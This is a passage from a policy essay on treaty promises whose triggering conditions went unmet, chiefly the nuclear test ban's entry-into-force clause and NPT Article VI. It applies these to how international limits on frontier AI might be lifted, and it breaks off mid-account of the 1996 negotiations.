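# Treaty promises whose conditions were never met, and what they imply for ending limits on frontier AI

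## What a triggering condition is and what holds while it is unmet

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature in 1996. Persico (2026) counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound that a state gives after signing. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first, and nine of them have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

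Those 44 ratifications are a triggering condition, meaning an event or finding that must occur before a promised obligation, benefit or release takes effect. The default is whatever holds while the condition is unmet. For the test ban, the default is the absence of a binding ban. States have lived under that default for thirty years, so the rules for the waiting period have mattered more than the promise itself. Temporary international limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) would raise the same problem, except that the condition would end a limit rather than start one.

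Much of the vocabulary comes from private law. In *Condition and Time Term*, Finkenauer (2012) defines a condition as a contract term that makes legal effects depend on a future event that may or may not happen. A suspensive condition holds an obligation back until the event occurs, and a resolutive condition ends an obligation when the event occurs. A time term depends on an event that is certain to come, such as a calendar date or somebody's death. The distinction between conditions and time terms matters in practice between states, although Finkenauer considers it rather theoretical because the same rules govern both. A triggering condition may never be met, whereas a long-stop date (a fixed date on which a change takes effect even if its condition is still unmet) always arrives. A sunset clause, which ends a restriction unless the parties renew it, can depend on either a date or a condition,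 and that choice determines whether the end is certain.

### Four kinds of condition

The test ban will become legally binding on its parties only when it enters into force, which requires the consent of certain states. The delay suits a holdout, meaning one of those states that withholds its consent, because it remains free to test, though so does every rival. On-site inspections must also wait for entry into force, as Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. The network of monitoring stations is more than 90 per cent complete and already collects data.

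Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the parties to pursue talks on nuclear disarmament in good faith but sets no deadline. This duty binds now, and no event has to happen first, so it is not strictly a triggering condition. It resembles an unmet condition only to the states that renounced nuclear weapons and expected disarmament in return. While they wait, their renunciation still binds them, and the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises keep their arsenals.

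The 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea was a staged exchange. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its own reactors, the United States would arrange for two new ones, and each side's steps depended on steps by the other. If such an exchange stalls, the two sides are left by default with whatever they have done so far, which benefits the side that has received more than it has delivered. That side can change from one stage to the next. The agreement was also a political one that neither state ratified as a treaty, so the law of treaties applies to it weakly, if at all.

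A lifting condition is one that must hold before states relax or end a restriction. Until it is met, the restriction stays in place by default. This favours the people the restriction protects, if it does protect them, and any incumbent, meaning a state or company that already has the restricted capability and may gain from delay. A holdout that withholds consent keeps the restriction in force, whereas a test-ban holdout prevents one from taking effect.

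| Kind of condition | Case | Default while unmet | Who gains from the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry into force | Test ban, 1996 | No binding ban | States that want to test, or to keep the option |
| Duty to negotiate, no date | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI | Other states' renunciation continues | The nuclear-weapon states |
| Staged exchange | North Korean reactors, 1994 | Steps already taken stand and the next ones stop | The side that has received more than it has given |
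| Lifting a restriction | A limit on frontier AI with a promised end | The restriction continues | Those whom it protects, and incumbents |

A promise to end limits on frontier AI would be a lifting condition, which determines how relevant each nuclear case is. The test ban is useful evidence about consent, because 179 ratifications were not enough when the treaty required ratification by particular states. But it reveals little about life under a stalled restriction, since the restriction never took effect. Article VI is more relevant to that question because states have lived under a restriction for decades while the promise made in return has remained open, but it has no trigger to study. The North Korean exchange is mostly relevant to how two sides that distrust each other can order their steps and check them.

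The world has no binding test ban because the treaty requires the consent of named states, and some have not given it. The same requirement in a clause for lifting limits on AI would have the opposite effect, keeping the limits in place indefinitely while it was unmet. People who agree about the legal history can still disagree about whether that would be a failure, depending on whether they fear lifting the limits too late more than too early.

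### What the law of treaties requires in the meantime

The general rules are in a 1969 convention, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). The convention itself took from May 1969 until January 1980 to enter into force. Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it is in force for them, which excludes the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the convention as a codification of customary law, which binds states without any treaty, so the exclusion matters less than it seems to.

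Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or its negotiators agree. If they settle nothing, it enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented, so any easier requirement has to be chosen deliberately. The clauses on consent, entry into force and the keeping of the official documents apply from the moment the negotiators adopt the text, which allows a treaty that is not yet in force to govern its own entry into force.

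Under Article 18, a state that has signed or ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it waits for entry into force. For a test ban, a nuclear explosion would be the most obvious example. A state that has signed subject to ratification can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. For a state that has ratified, the duty lasts while entry into force is pending, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed", but the convention does not specify how many years count as undue delay. Oddly, on the plain wording, a state that has ratified can argue after a very long wait that the delay itself has released it, while a state that has only signed cannot. Article 18 places no duty on a state that has neither signed nor ratified, which The Korea Times reports is the case for India, Pakistan and North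 Korea.

Under Article 25, states may apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Provisional application can therefore start inspections or data-sharing among willing states, but it can do little to stop a state that changes its mind from leaving.

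Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties says that every treaty in force binds its parties and that they must perform it in good faith. A state that has not ratified the test ban cannot breach Article 26 by testing, even if it acts in bad faith. A nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can breach the duty to negotiate, because that treaty is in force. A party to an AI agreement that was in force and contained a lifting condition could likewise breach its obligations. The legal duty of good faith therefore applies while parties wait for a condition that would release them from a treaty's limits, but mostly does not apply while states wait for a treaty to enter into force.

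A treaty can move further from meeting its condition for entry into force. Under Article 55, a treaty already in force does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number it needed at the start, but no similar rule preserves progress made before entry into force. Russia ratified the test ban and then revoked its ratification in 2023, and Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* now counts 35 of the 44 required ratifications.

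If a restriction is already in force and the condition for lifting it stays unmet, Article 54 allows the parties to end the treaty at any time if they all agree. But any party that prefers to keep the restriction can again refuse, so this is little help against a holdout. Article 60 matters more for staged exchanges. If one party to a two-sided treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for suspending or terminating the treaty, in whole or in part. This is the legal form of the reply "you stopped, so we stopped". Article 60 applies only to treaties, which Article 2 defines as written agreements, governed by international law, between states, so it does not cover political understandings.

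### Duties to try and duties to succeed

Article VI is hard to enforce because of the kind of obligation it imposes, not because of ratification. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to try, from an obligation of result, which is a duty to reach a stated outcome. For example, Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement on climate change requires each country to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving the emissions target it has set for itself. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* classes this as an obligation of conduct. On that reading, a country breaks the rule if it adopts a target and then does nothing, but not if it takes serious measures and still misses the target.

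A complaining state can prove breach of an obligation of result by pointing to the missing outcome, but for an obligation of conduct it must show how the other side behaved, for instance that it refused to meet or came only to repeat a position it would never change. That evidence is harder to collect, and a state with competent diplomats can usually produce a record of meetings. The passage of time alone proves little, although a very long period without progress makes the claim of good faith harder to believe.

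Not everyone considers the distinction reliable. The English international lawyer Ian Brownlie warned that it creates uncertainty when courts apply it to treaties whose drafters did not have it in mind. His warning has some force for any clause that mixes the two, such as a duty to negotiate "towards" something. It also suggests that drafters of new agreements should state in the text which they mean. "The parties shall lift the limits when the following tests are passed" contains a triggering condition, while "the parties shall work towards lifting the limits" does not.

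### When a party blocks the condition itself

A party who benefits while a condition is unmet may be the one who kept it from being met. Roman law, as Finkenauer recounts, treated a condition as fulfilled if the party who stood to gain from its failure had prevented its fulfilment. Section 162 of the German Civil Code keeps this rule. In the English version in LawEuro's *Conditions and specification of time*, it applies when the party who would lose by the condition's fulfilment prevents it "in bad faith". Article 156 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, in Lawbrary's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, does the same.

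The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, contain a milder version. Under the article reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, a party that wrongly prevents a condition from being fulfilled may not rely on its non-fulfilment, and a party that wrongly brings a condition about may not rely on its fulfilment. The second rule also matters for lifting conditions, because a state that faked the evidence for its own release would violate it.

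International law has its own version of the principle, stated in the Chorzów Factory case of 1927. Poland had taken over a factory in Upper Silesia from German companies, and Germany sought compensation before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. Poland objected that the companies could go to other tribunals. But a convention between the two countries entitled owners to notice and a hearing before any dispossession, and Poland had provided neither. The Court dismissed the objection by ten votes to three. It held that, under a generally accepted principle, a party cannot take advantage of the other's failure to perform an obligation or seek redress if it prevented the other from doing so "by some illegal act". The dispute concerned access to a tribunal, so applying the principle to a treaty's triggering condition requires an analogy,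 though a close one.

The scope of the principle is less settled than these texts suggest. In *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury November* (2025), the buyers' breach of contract had stopped a condition for the payment of deposits from being fulfilled, but the UK Supreme Court refused to treat the condition as fulfilled. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Paying the price* explains that the sellers could not claim the deposits as a debt and had to seek damages for the breach. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court rules no deemed fulfilment of conditions precedent in English law* (2025) adds that the judges traced the contrary idea in an older case, *Mackay v Dick*, to a doctrine borrowed from civil law. National legal systems therefore agree that wrongful prevention has consequences, but even they disagree about whether the condition counts as met.

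The larger problem with applying the principle to treaties is that every version of it requires wrongful conduct, whether an illegal act, bad faith or the breach of some duty to cooperate. A state that declines to ratify has normally done none of these, since ratification is how it chooses to be bound. Treating the missing ratification as given would impose a treaty on a state that never accepted it, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty cannot create obligations for outside states without their consent. A similar case in private law is what Finkenauer calls the discretionary condition, which depends only on a party's later declaration that it wants the contract to take effect. Legal systems usually hold such a condition invalid because the party has not yet committed itself to anything, but in treaty law the same arrangement is ordinary practice.

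The principle applies more readily once a treaty is in force and its parties owe each other specific help in meeting a condition. Suppose an AI agreement allowed its limits to end only after an inspection report, and obliged every party to admit the inspectors. A party that refused to admit them could hardly cite the missing report as a reason to keep the limits. If the agreement instead gave each party a free vote on ending the limits, a party could vote no every year, for any reason or none, and neither Chorzów nor section 162 would prevent this.

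## 1965–1995: A disarmament duty without a date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under the text in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, these states undertake never to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that they are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons.

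The five nuclear-weapon states promised less than the non-nuclear states did. Article I forbids them to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear state build them, a duty that also protects their own lead. Article IV obliges all parties that can do so to help others with civil nuclear energy. Article V promised cheap access to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, but almost nothing came of it. Disarmament, under Article VI, was therefore the main thing the non-nuclear states could hope to receive for renouncing nuclear weapons.

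The treaty sets deadlines elsewhere. A non-nuclear state that joined at the start had to open talks on its safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. So the drafters knew how to put a timetable on a duty to negotiate, but they put none in Article VI.

States disagreed from the beginning about whether the treaty was an exchange at all. Shaker (1980) recounts in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the nuclear-weapon states and some of their allies did not regard renouncing nuclear weapons as a sacrifice, because the treaty itself would make the non-nuclear states more secure. On that view, non-nuclear states mostly gain protection from one another, and disarmament is an extra. If they instead renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for disarmament, the nuclear-weapon states have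 not yet done their part.

### What Article VI leaves open

Article VI is a single sentence that begins "Each of the Parties", so the duty falls on Fiji as well as the United States. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore answer a complaint by pointing to what others have failed to do.

The parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith". This is an obligation of conduct, so the article does not require them to conclude an agreement. It also does not specify who must take part in the talks, where they should happen, or whether a state acts in bad faith by refusing one negotiation while offering another.

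The article calls for talks on "effective measures" but names none. A ceiling on missile numbers, a test ban or the destruction of every warhead might each count. In practice, modest measures dominated the talks. Shaker's history of the first decade has about sixty pages on attempts to stop the arms race, mainly the American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, and only a few on nuclear disarmament as such.

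The phrase that looks most like a deadline, "at an early date", comes between "cessation of the nuclear arms race" and "and to nuclear disarmament". Read strictly, the phrase applies only to stopping the arms race, and disarmament has no date attached. In the preamble, the parties likewise intend to end the arms race "at the earliest possible date" but only to take measures "in the direction of" nuclear disarmament.

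The last item in Article VI is a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also reduce conventional forces. The article's grammar makes this a separate subject of negotiation, but the preamble refers to eliminating nuclear arsenals "pursuant to" such a treaty. A nuclear-weapon state can use that wording to argue that it may keep its warheads until every state gives up nearly all its weapons.

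A legal article, *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), defends a narrow reading of Article VI based on its text and negotiating history, and criticises the International Court of Justice for its broader comments in 1996. The wording gives the narrow reading a good deal of support. The negotiating history partly supports it too, but also shows that the non-nuclear states had asked for more.

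### How the wording came about

On 19 November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, catalogued as *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966). One of its principles was that a treaty should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The Assembly had limited control over what that balance would be. A delegate in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965) said that any treaty would have to rest from the outset on agreement between the nuclear powers, and that the Assembly's task was to give the negotiators in Geneva a mandate.

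Those negotiators sat in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, whose eight non-aligned members included India, Sweden and Mexico. In August 1966 the eight submitted a joint memorandum listing steps that a treaty could include, either as provisions or as declarations of intention. According to Shaker, these steps included a ban on using nuclear weapons and security assurances for states that had none. The treaty's articles included neither. The nuclear powers instead offered a Security Council resolution on assurances, which passed in June 1968 with five abstentions, including those of India, Brazil and Pakistan.

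*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) collects declassified American records of what happened next. In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, warned of the non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". In May Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the American negotiator William Foster that the treaty "should lead to disarmament rather than just a weapons freeze". Foster agreed with the aim but doubted that he could put specific measures in the text and still get a meaningful treaty. He offered a statement of intentions, with a review conference to assess progress. In September Secretary of State Dean Rusk also resisted making disarmament a legal requirement, and pointed out that France and China were not taking part in the talks.

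Washington and Moscow had submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The Arms Control Association's *Unmet Promise* notes that these mentioned the objective of nuclear disarmament in the preamble. The following month, Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed turning the preamble's aims into a separate article. His text differs from the final one in four ways.

| | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | Article VI as adopted |
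| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owes the duty | Each nuclear-weapon state | Each party |
| Pace | "With all speed and perseverance" | "At an early date", for ending the arms race |
| Purpose of the talks | "To arrive at further agreements" | Negotiations "on effective measures" |
| Named steps | End all weapon tests, stop manufacture, liquidate stockpiles, remove weapons from arsenals | None, apart from a treaty on general and complete disarmament |

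The American and Soviet negotiators, Adrian Fisher and Alexei Roshchin, reworked the Mexican text until both governments could accept it. Sweden later secured the explicit reference to "nuclear disarmament". Burr concludes that the two powers agreed to the article mainly to win votes for the treaty, and that they could tolerate it because a test ban and a halt to producing bomb material were already on their agenda.

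Mexico's draft, like the final treaty, set a duty to negotiate but no deadline. The superpowers removed its list of steps, and this probably mattered more for enforcement than any wording about speed. With the list, a complaining state could have asked when the talks on stopping manufacture had last met. Without it, almost any arms-control meeting could count as fulfilling the duty. The list survives in the preamble, but only as a statement of wishes.

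The non-nuclear states did obtain a way to keep pressing for disarmament. Japan, Romania, Sweden and Italy pushed for periodic reviews, and Article VIII provides for a conference after five years, then others every five years if a majority wants them. India judged the treaty too unequal and never signed it.

### A date for a different decision

Article X(2) limited the treaty's first term to 25 years from its entry into force. In 1995, a conference had to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Unlike an ordinary sunset clause, the article gave the conference no option to end the treaty immediately. It also did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

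A majority of all the parties would decide on extension, a rule that was valuable to the non-nuclear states. They could not amend Article VI to add a timetable without the approval of every nuclear-weapon state, which Article VIII requires for any change, but on extension each of those five states had only one vote among 178. A discontented state could also leave at three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but few states wanted to give up the treaty's protection or their access to civil nuclear supplies.

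So 1995 was the one time the non-nuclear states could jointly withhold something the nuclear powers wanted. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), an assessment by a disarmament research group four months after the conference, records that four of the five nuclear powers had made a permanent treaty a major aim of their foreign policy. Before the conference, they applied pressure and also made promises, including new security assurances to non-nuclear members.

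### The conference of 1995

The parties met in New York from 17 April to 12 May and considered three proposals. Canada proposed extending the treaty indefinitely, with 103 sponsors at first and 111 in the end. Mexico also proposed indefinite extension but attached recommendations on disarmament. Indonesia, eventually joined by thirteen co-sponsors, proposed extending the treaty for rolling periods of 25 years.

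In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), the delegate from Malaysia, one of those co-sponsors, said the rolling option would in effect keep the treaty going indefinitely. He or she said the option would also give members a legal basis for judging at intervals whether the nuclear states had complied with Article VI. Nigeria wanted each period to have defined objectives and a programme of action.

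Opponents of permanence were outnumbered. A majority of the 178 parties was 90, and Canada's proposal had comfortably more sponsors than that. Malaysia and Nigeria both maintained that a secret or free vote would have gone differently, and Iran complained that the nuclear powers had gathered support "by any means possible". The pressure was certainly heavy, but at least 22 sponsors would have had to withhold their support in a secret vote to bring the number below 90. The true figure was probably higher, because South Africa favoured permanence without sponsoring Canada's text.

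The Acronym Institute puts much of the blame on the non-aligned states. South Africa spent more than two months trying to unite them behind rolling periods. Nigeria thought it could get a shorter term of 10 to 15 years, Egypt was preoccupied with Israel's nuclear programme, and Mexico's currency crisis left it poorly placed to resist Washington. The leaders did not try to agree on a position until a meeting in Bandung in late April, when the conference was half over, and many African members refused to follow them. By then South Africa had switched to supporting permanence and had proposed pairing it with a set of disarmament principles and tougher reviews.

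That proposal became the basis of the settlement. On 11 May the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, put three linked decisions to the meeting, and the parties adopted them without a vote. The extension decision, in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1995), provides that, "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty shall continue in force indefinitely. This wording let states that disliked permanence acknowledge that a majority supported it without endorsing it themselves. Malaysia immediately put on record that there was no consensus, and Syria declared that it could not agree while Israel stayed outside the treaty.

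In return the non-nuclear states received four things. The first two were in a programme of action. It called for the Geneva negotiators to complete a comprehensive test ban "no later than 1996", and for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of talks on a fissile-material cut-off, a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Third, a separate decision strengthened the reviews by adding ten-day preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a conference, beginning in 1997, and by asking conferences to identify future steps as well as assess past ones. Fourth, the conference adopted a resolution on the Middle East, sponsored by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It called on every state in the region to join the treaty, and on all parties to make their "utmost efforts" towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

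The delegates disagreed at once about whether the extension was conditional. The American ambassador, Thomas Graham, told reporters that the extension was legally binding, that the decisions on principles and reviews were "politically binding", and that the drafters had deliberately avoided making the extension conditional. Iran's ambassador called the outcome a "conditional indefinite extension". Graham's reading fits the text better. The extension decision's preamble emphasises the other two decisions, but its operative sentence contains no condition, and nothing in the package would end the permanent extension if the promises were not kept. The non-nuclear states therefore delivered their side of the bargain in full that day and accepted undertakings in exchange.

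### What the package delivered

The test ban was the only one of the four with a deadline for a result, and negotiators finished its text in 1996. Crediting the deadline alone would be too simple, since the talks were already under way before the conference met.

The cut-off talks have still not produced a treaty. In March 1995, two months before the extension, the Conference on Disarmament, the consensus-based forum in Geneva that succeeded the Eighteen-Nation Committee, agreed on a negotiating mandate. It then failed to set up a committee to negotiate under it. Some non-aligned states wanted a parallel committee on nuclear disarmament, which the United States, France and the United Kingdom refused, and each side would accept the other's priority only if its own was met. Pakistan wanted the ban to cover existing stockpiles, and India, which held more plutonium, objected. The session closed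 in September without agreement on a committee for 1996. Burr attributes the later deadlock to the rivalry between India and Pakistan and to a lack of international agreement on verification, and finds that the effort was still stalled under President Obama. When the parties met in May 2026, even a reference to moratoriums on production was dropped from the draft outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

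The promise had a weakness from the start, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had undertaken to begin and conclude a negotiation in a forum where India and Pakistan, which are not parties to the treaty, could block it.

The Middle East resolution had the same defect in a plainer form. Israel attended the 1995 conference as an observer and had no part in the decisions. The resolution does not name Israel, although Arab delegations made clear that they meant its nuclear facilities. The General Assembly did not move to convene a conference on the zone until more than two decades later, with a draft decision in October 2018, and the first session, in November 2019, ended with a political declaration (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The region still has no such zone, and Israel remains outside the treaty (Arms Control Association, *Timeline of the Nuclear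 Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*).

The promise of stronger reviews was the easiest to keep, because it only required states to meet. The additional meetings took place but have not reliably produced agreement, and the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. At its close, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected.

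### Did permanence end the leverage?

Nigeria's delegate predicted in 1995 that extending the treaty indefinitely without a timetable would remove the urge to negotiate quickly on disarmament. Malaysia's delegate called the extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear states. Events in the following weeks seemed to support their warnings. The conference had asked the nuclear states to exercise "utmost restraint" on testing until a test ban took effect. France and China had secured that wording in place of the moratorium Mexico demanded. China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after the extension, and in June France announced that it would resume testing.

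According to the Acronym Institute, a senior Western delegate said that China had planned its test for early May and that diplomats had worked to delay it until the conference was over. The Pentagon had reportedly received permission to argue for continued small tests as long as it waited until the extension was secure. If these reports are right, the deadline led the nuclear states to postpone their plans by a few weeks.

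There is also some evidence of a larger effect. As 1995 approached, the nuclear powers entered test-ban negotiations, accepted a mandate for cut-off talks and updated their security assurances. But the arms race had accelerated for most of the treaty's 25 years under the same deadline, and the deepest cuts came with the end of the Cold War. The Acronym Institute, which wanted faster disarmament, concluded that the leverage had been very weak. It suspected that a 25-year term influences governments only in about its last five years, while a much shorter term gives military planners a reason to prepare for the treaty's collapse.

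Supporters of permanence also replied that most members wanted the treaty anyway. To threaten to withhold the extension, a non-nuclear state had to be willing to see its neighbours released from their own promises not to build nuclear weapons, and few were. American intelligence had once warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to go nuclear, but the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) counts only five more that built weapons after the treaty opened for signature. How much the treaty contributed to this is debatable. But a government that gave it even part of the credit would hesitate to risk the extension, and the nuclear powers knew this.

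The reply is convincing about the threat to let the treaty end, but less so against rolling periods, which would have extended the treaty past 1995 and set another decision for 2020. Members could have kept the protection they valued and still had a date on which the five nuclear states needed their votes. It is doubtful that members would have used that leverage, given how they handled the 1995 decision, and a more automatic renewal would have left them less to bargain with. The Acronym Institute thought in 1995 that the nuclear states might even have conceded more for permanence than for another 25 years. That judgement depended on the new reviews working, and it looks too hopeful now.

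The non-nuclear states could bargain by threatening to end their own restraint, but ending it would have hurt them too. States that accepted limits on frontier AI in return for a promise of later release from them would be in much the same position if they also feared what their rivals would do without the limits. A renewal date would help them only to the extent that they were willing to vote against renewal, or could win smaller concessions that the other side would rather grant than argue about. In 1995 the non-nuclear states won several such concessions and gave up the renewal date in exchange.

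## 1994–1996: Why the test ban needs 44 named ratifications

The Conference on Disarmament had a test-ban text ready in 1996, the year promised to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, but very few delegations liked its clause on entry into force. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications, and no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Not all of them have done so, so the 180 days have not begun.

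If the treaty is still not in force three years after opening for signature, the states that have ratified it may hold a conference each year. The conference's task, as reproduced in NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, is to "decide by consensus what measures, consistent with international law" could speed up ratification. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, stated for the record that these measures did not include the Security Council's enforcement powers. The conference also cannot waive the missing ratifications. That leaves it with persuasion and perhaps provisional application, according to the Acronym Institute's *Objectives and Implementation* (1997).

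The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the 44 as the states that took part in the negotiations and had power or research reactors at the time. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) gives the exact test, which was a little narrower. A state had to be a participating member of the Conference on 18 June 1996 and appear in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with research reactors (1995) or power reactors (1996). The date mattered because the Conference had admitted 23 new members, including Israel and North Korea, on 17 June. The same rule applied a week earlier would have included neither country.

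The word "participating" kept Yugoslavia and Iraq off the list. The Conference had barred Yugoslavia during its wars, and the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify. At least some negotiators therefore understood that a place on the list would be valuable to a hostile government.

Johnson followed the talks from Geneva, had campaigned for a test ban, and later interviewed the British, Russian, Chinese, American and Dutch ambassadors. The Conference's own records are an independent check on her book, but the Acronym Institute's reports are not, because she co-founded the institute.

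### A number, five states or a list

Supporters of a simple numerical threshold wanted to prevent any single government from blocking the treaty. Australia and Indonesia suggested 60 ratifications and Japan only 30, expecting international pressure to bring in the rest once the ban was in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had required 65 ratifications, from any states. The United States could also accept a number, as long as the five nuclear-weapon states were among those ratifying.

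Russia, Britain and China wanted the list to also include India, Israel and Pakistan, the three "threshold" states that were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and able to make nuclear weapons. Russia based its list on the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of reactors and nuclear research, Britain at first on the Conference's membership, and China on both.

Several delegations proposed ways to apply the treaty even if some listed states had not ratified it. The Americans proposed that ratifying states could meet after two years and waive the requirement for the remaining states, but only once all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking". Austria proposed that a conference of ratifying states could decide to apply the treaty provisionally. The United States objected that provisional application would lack the legal force needed to inspect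 a suspected violator that refused to cooperate.

| Formula | Who proposed or backed it | Would the 179 ratifications of 2026 satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plain number of states | Japan (30), Australia and Indonesia (60), India in August 1996 (65) | Yes |
| A number that includes the five nuclear-weapon states | Sweden's 1993 draft (40 in all); the United States | No, three of the five are missing |
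| Nearly all of a list | Iran (65 of 68 states with nuclear technology); the United States as one option (95 per cent) | No, at least nine are missing |
| All of a list, unless ratifying states waive it | Australia's 1996 draft | Only if they chose to waive |
| All of a list | Russia, Britain and China; France until 1996 | No |

The last column is only a rough guide, because governments might have behaved differently under another rule. Still, few of the compromises would have worked. The American formula was much milder than the treaty's, but it would also have failed, since the United States and China have never ratified and Russia has revoked its ratification. Only a rule requiring a set number of ratifications from any countries, or a waiver that did not depend on the nuclear-weapon states, would have produced a binding ban by now.

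### The argument for a strict list

Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join. Nearly all the others had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a test ban among them would add little and would bind only some of the states able to test. David Davis, then a minister of state, likewise told Parliament in June 1996 that to be fully effective against proliferation, the ban needed to include every nuclear-capable state that no other treaty already barred from testing.

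Pakistan made the fullest case, in a statement in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996). It argued that if any capable state kept the right to test, the others would keep it too, because their security interests are linked. It called the test ban an "all or nothing" treaty and opposed any change to Article XIV.

This argument is serious because a government that stops testing while its rival remains free to test takes a real risk, which grows if the rival is improving its weapons. But there were other possible protections besides a strict list. The treaty lets a party withdraw when extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, and Pakistan announced in the same statement that a nuclear explosion by another state would be sufficient grounds. Some delegations also suggested letting a state ratify on condition that the treaty would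 not bind it until a particular rival had ratified. That would have allowed Pakistan to wait for India without making everybody else wait, but nobody formally proposed it.

In March 1996 the British delegation proposed what it really wanted, which was to require ratification only by states that had nuclear facilities and were not bound by any treaty to forgo nuclear weapons. These were the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Pakistan adopted the idea at once, but hardly anyone else liked it. Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise the three threshold states as nuclear powers, and Egypt would not accept anything that seemed to recognise an Israeli bomb. Israel and India objected to being singled out.

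A longer list made the treaty depend on the same eight states without appearing to single them out, but it also gave other states a veto, a drawback the negotiators seem to have weighed very little. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), names the nine Annex 2 states that have not ratified as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Egypt, Iran and North Korea were not among the eight, but acquired a veto because they had reactors and seats in the Conference.

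### How the list got into the text

Delegates and campaigners paid little attention to entry into force until the spring of 1996. They assumed the clause would be settled easily near the end, as it had been in earlier negotiations. Meanwhile, the General Assembly had asked for a treaty that states could sign by September.

On 28 May Ramaker presented his first complete draft. It made entry into force depend on ratification by 37 states that were to host certain seismic stations or radionuclide laboratories in the treaty's monitoring network. Johnson reports that Ramaker later called this a placeholder, meant to provoke delegations into finding something better. According to senior Dutch officials, China and Russia had warned him that they would reject any draft as a basis for talks unless it bound all eight nuclear-capable states. Russia's ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, then said he was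 satisfied with the clause and treated it as final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it, which made it very hard to remove.

Linking the clause to the monitoring network also damaged the network, because India withdrew its stations on 26 June. Some of the British scientists who had helped design the system were dismayed that a British-backed idea had driven India out.

The dangers were no secret. On 20 June Mexico's ambassador, Antonio de Icaza, warned that a single state could delay the treaty, and for reasons unrelated to testing, as the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) records. The same day Ramaker offered an alternative in stages:

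1. The treaty would enter into force once all the states with the specified monitoring facilities had ratified.
2. If they had not done so after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, and the treaty would take effect 180 days later unless a ratifying state asked for a conference.
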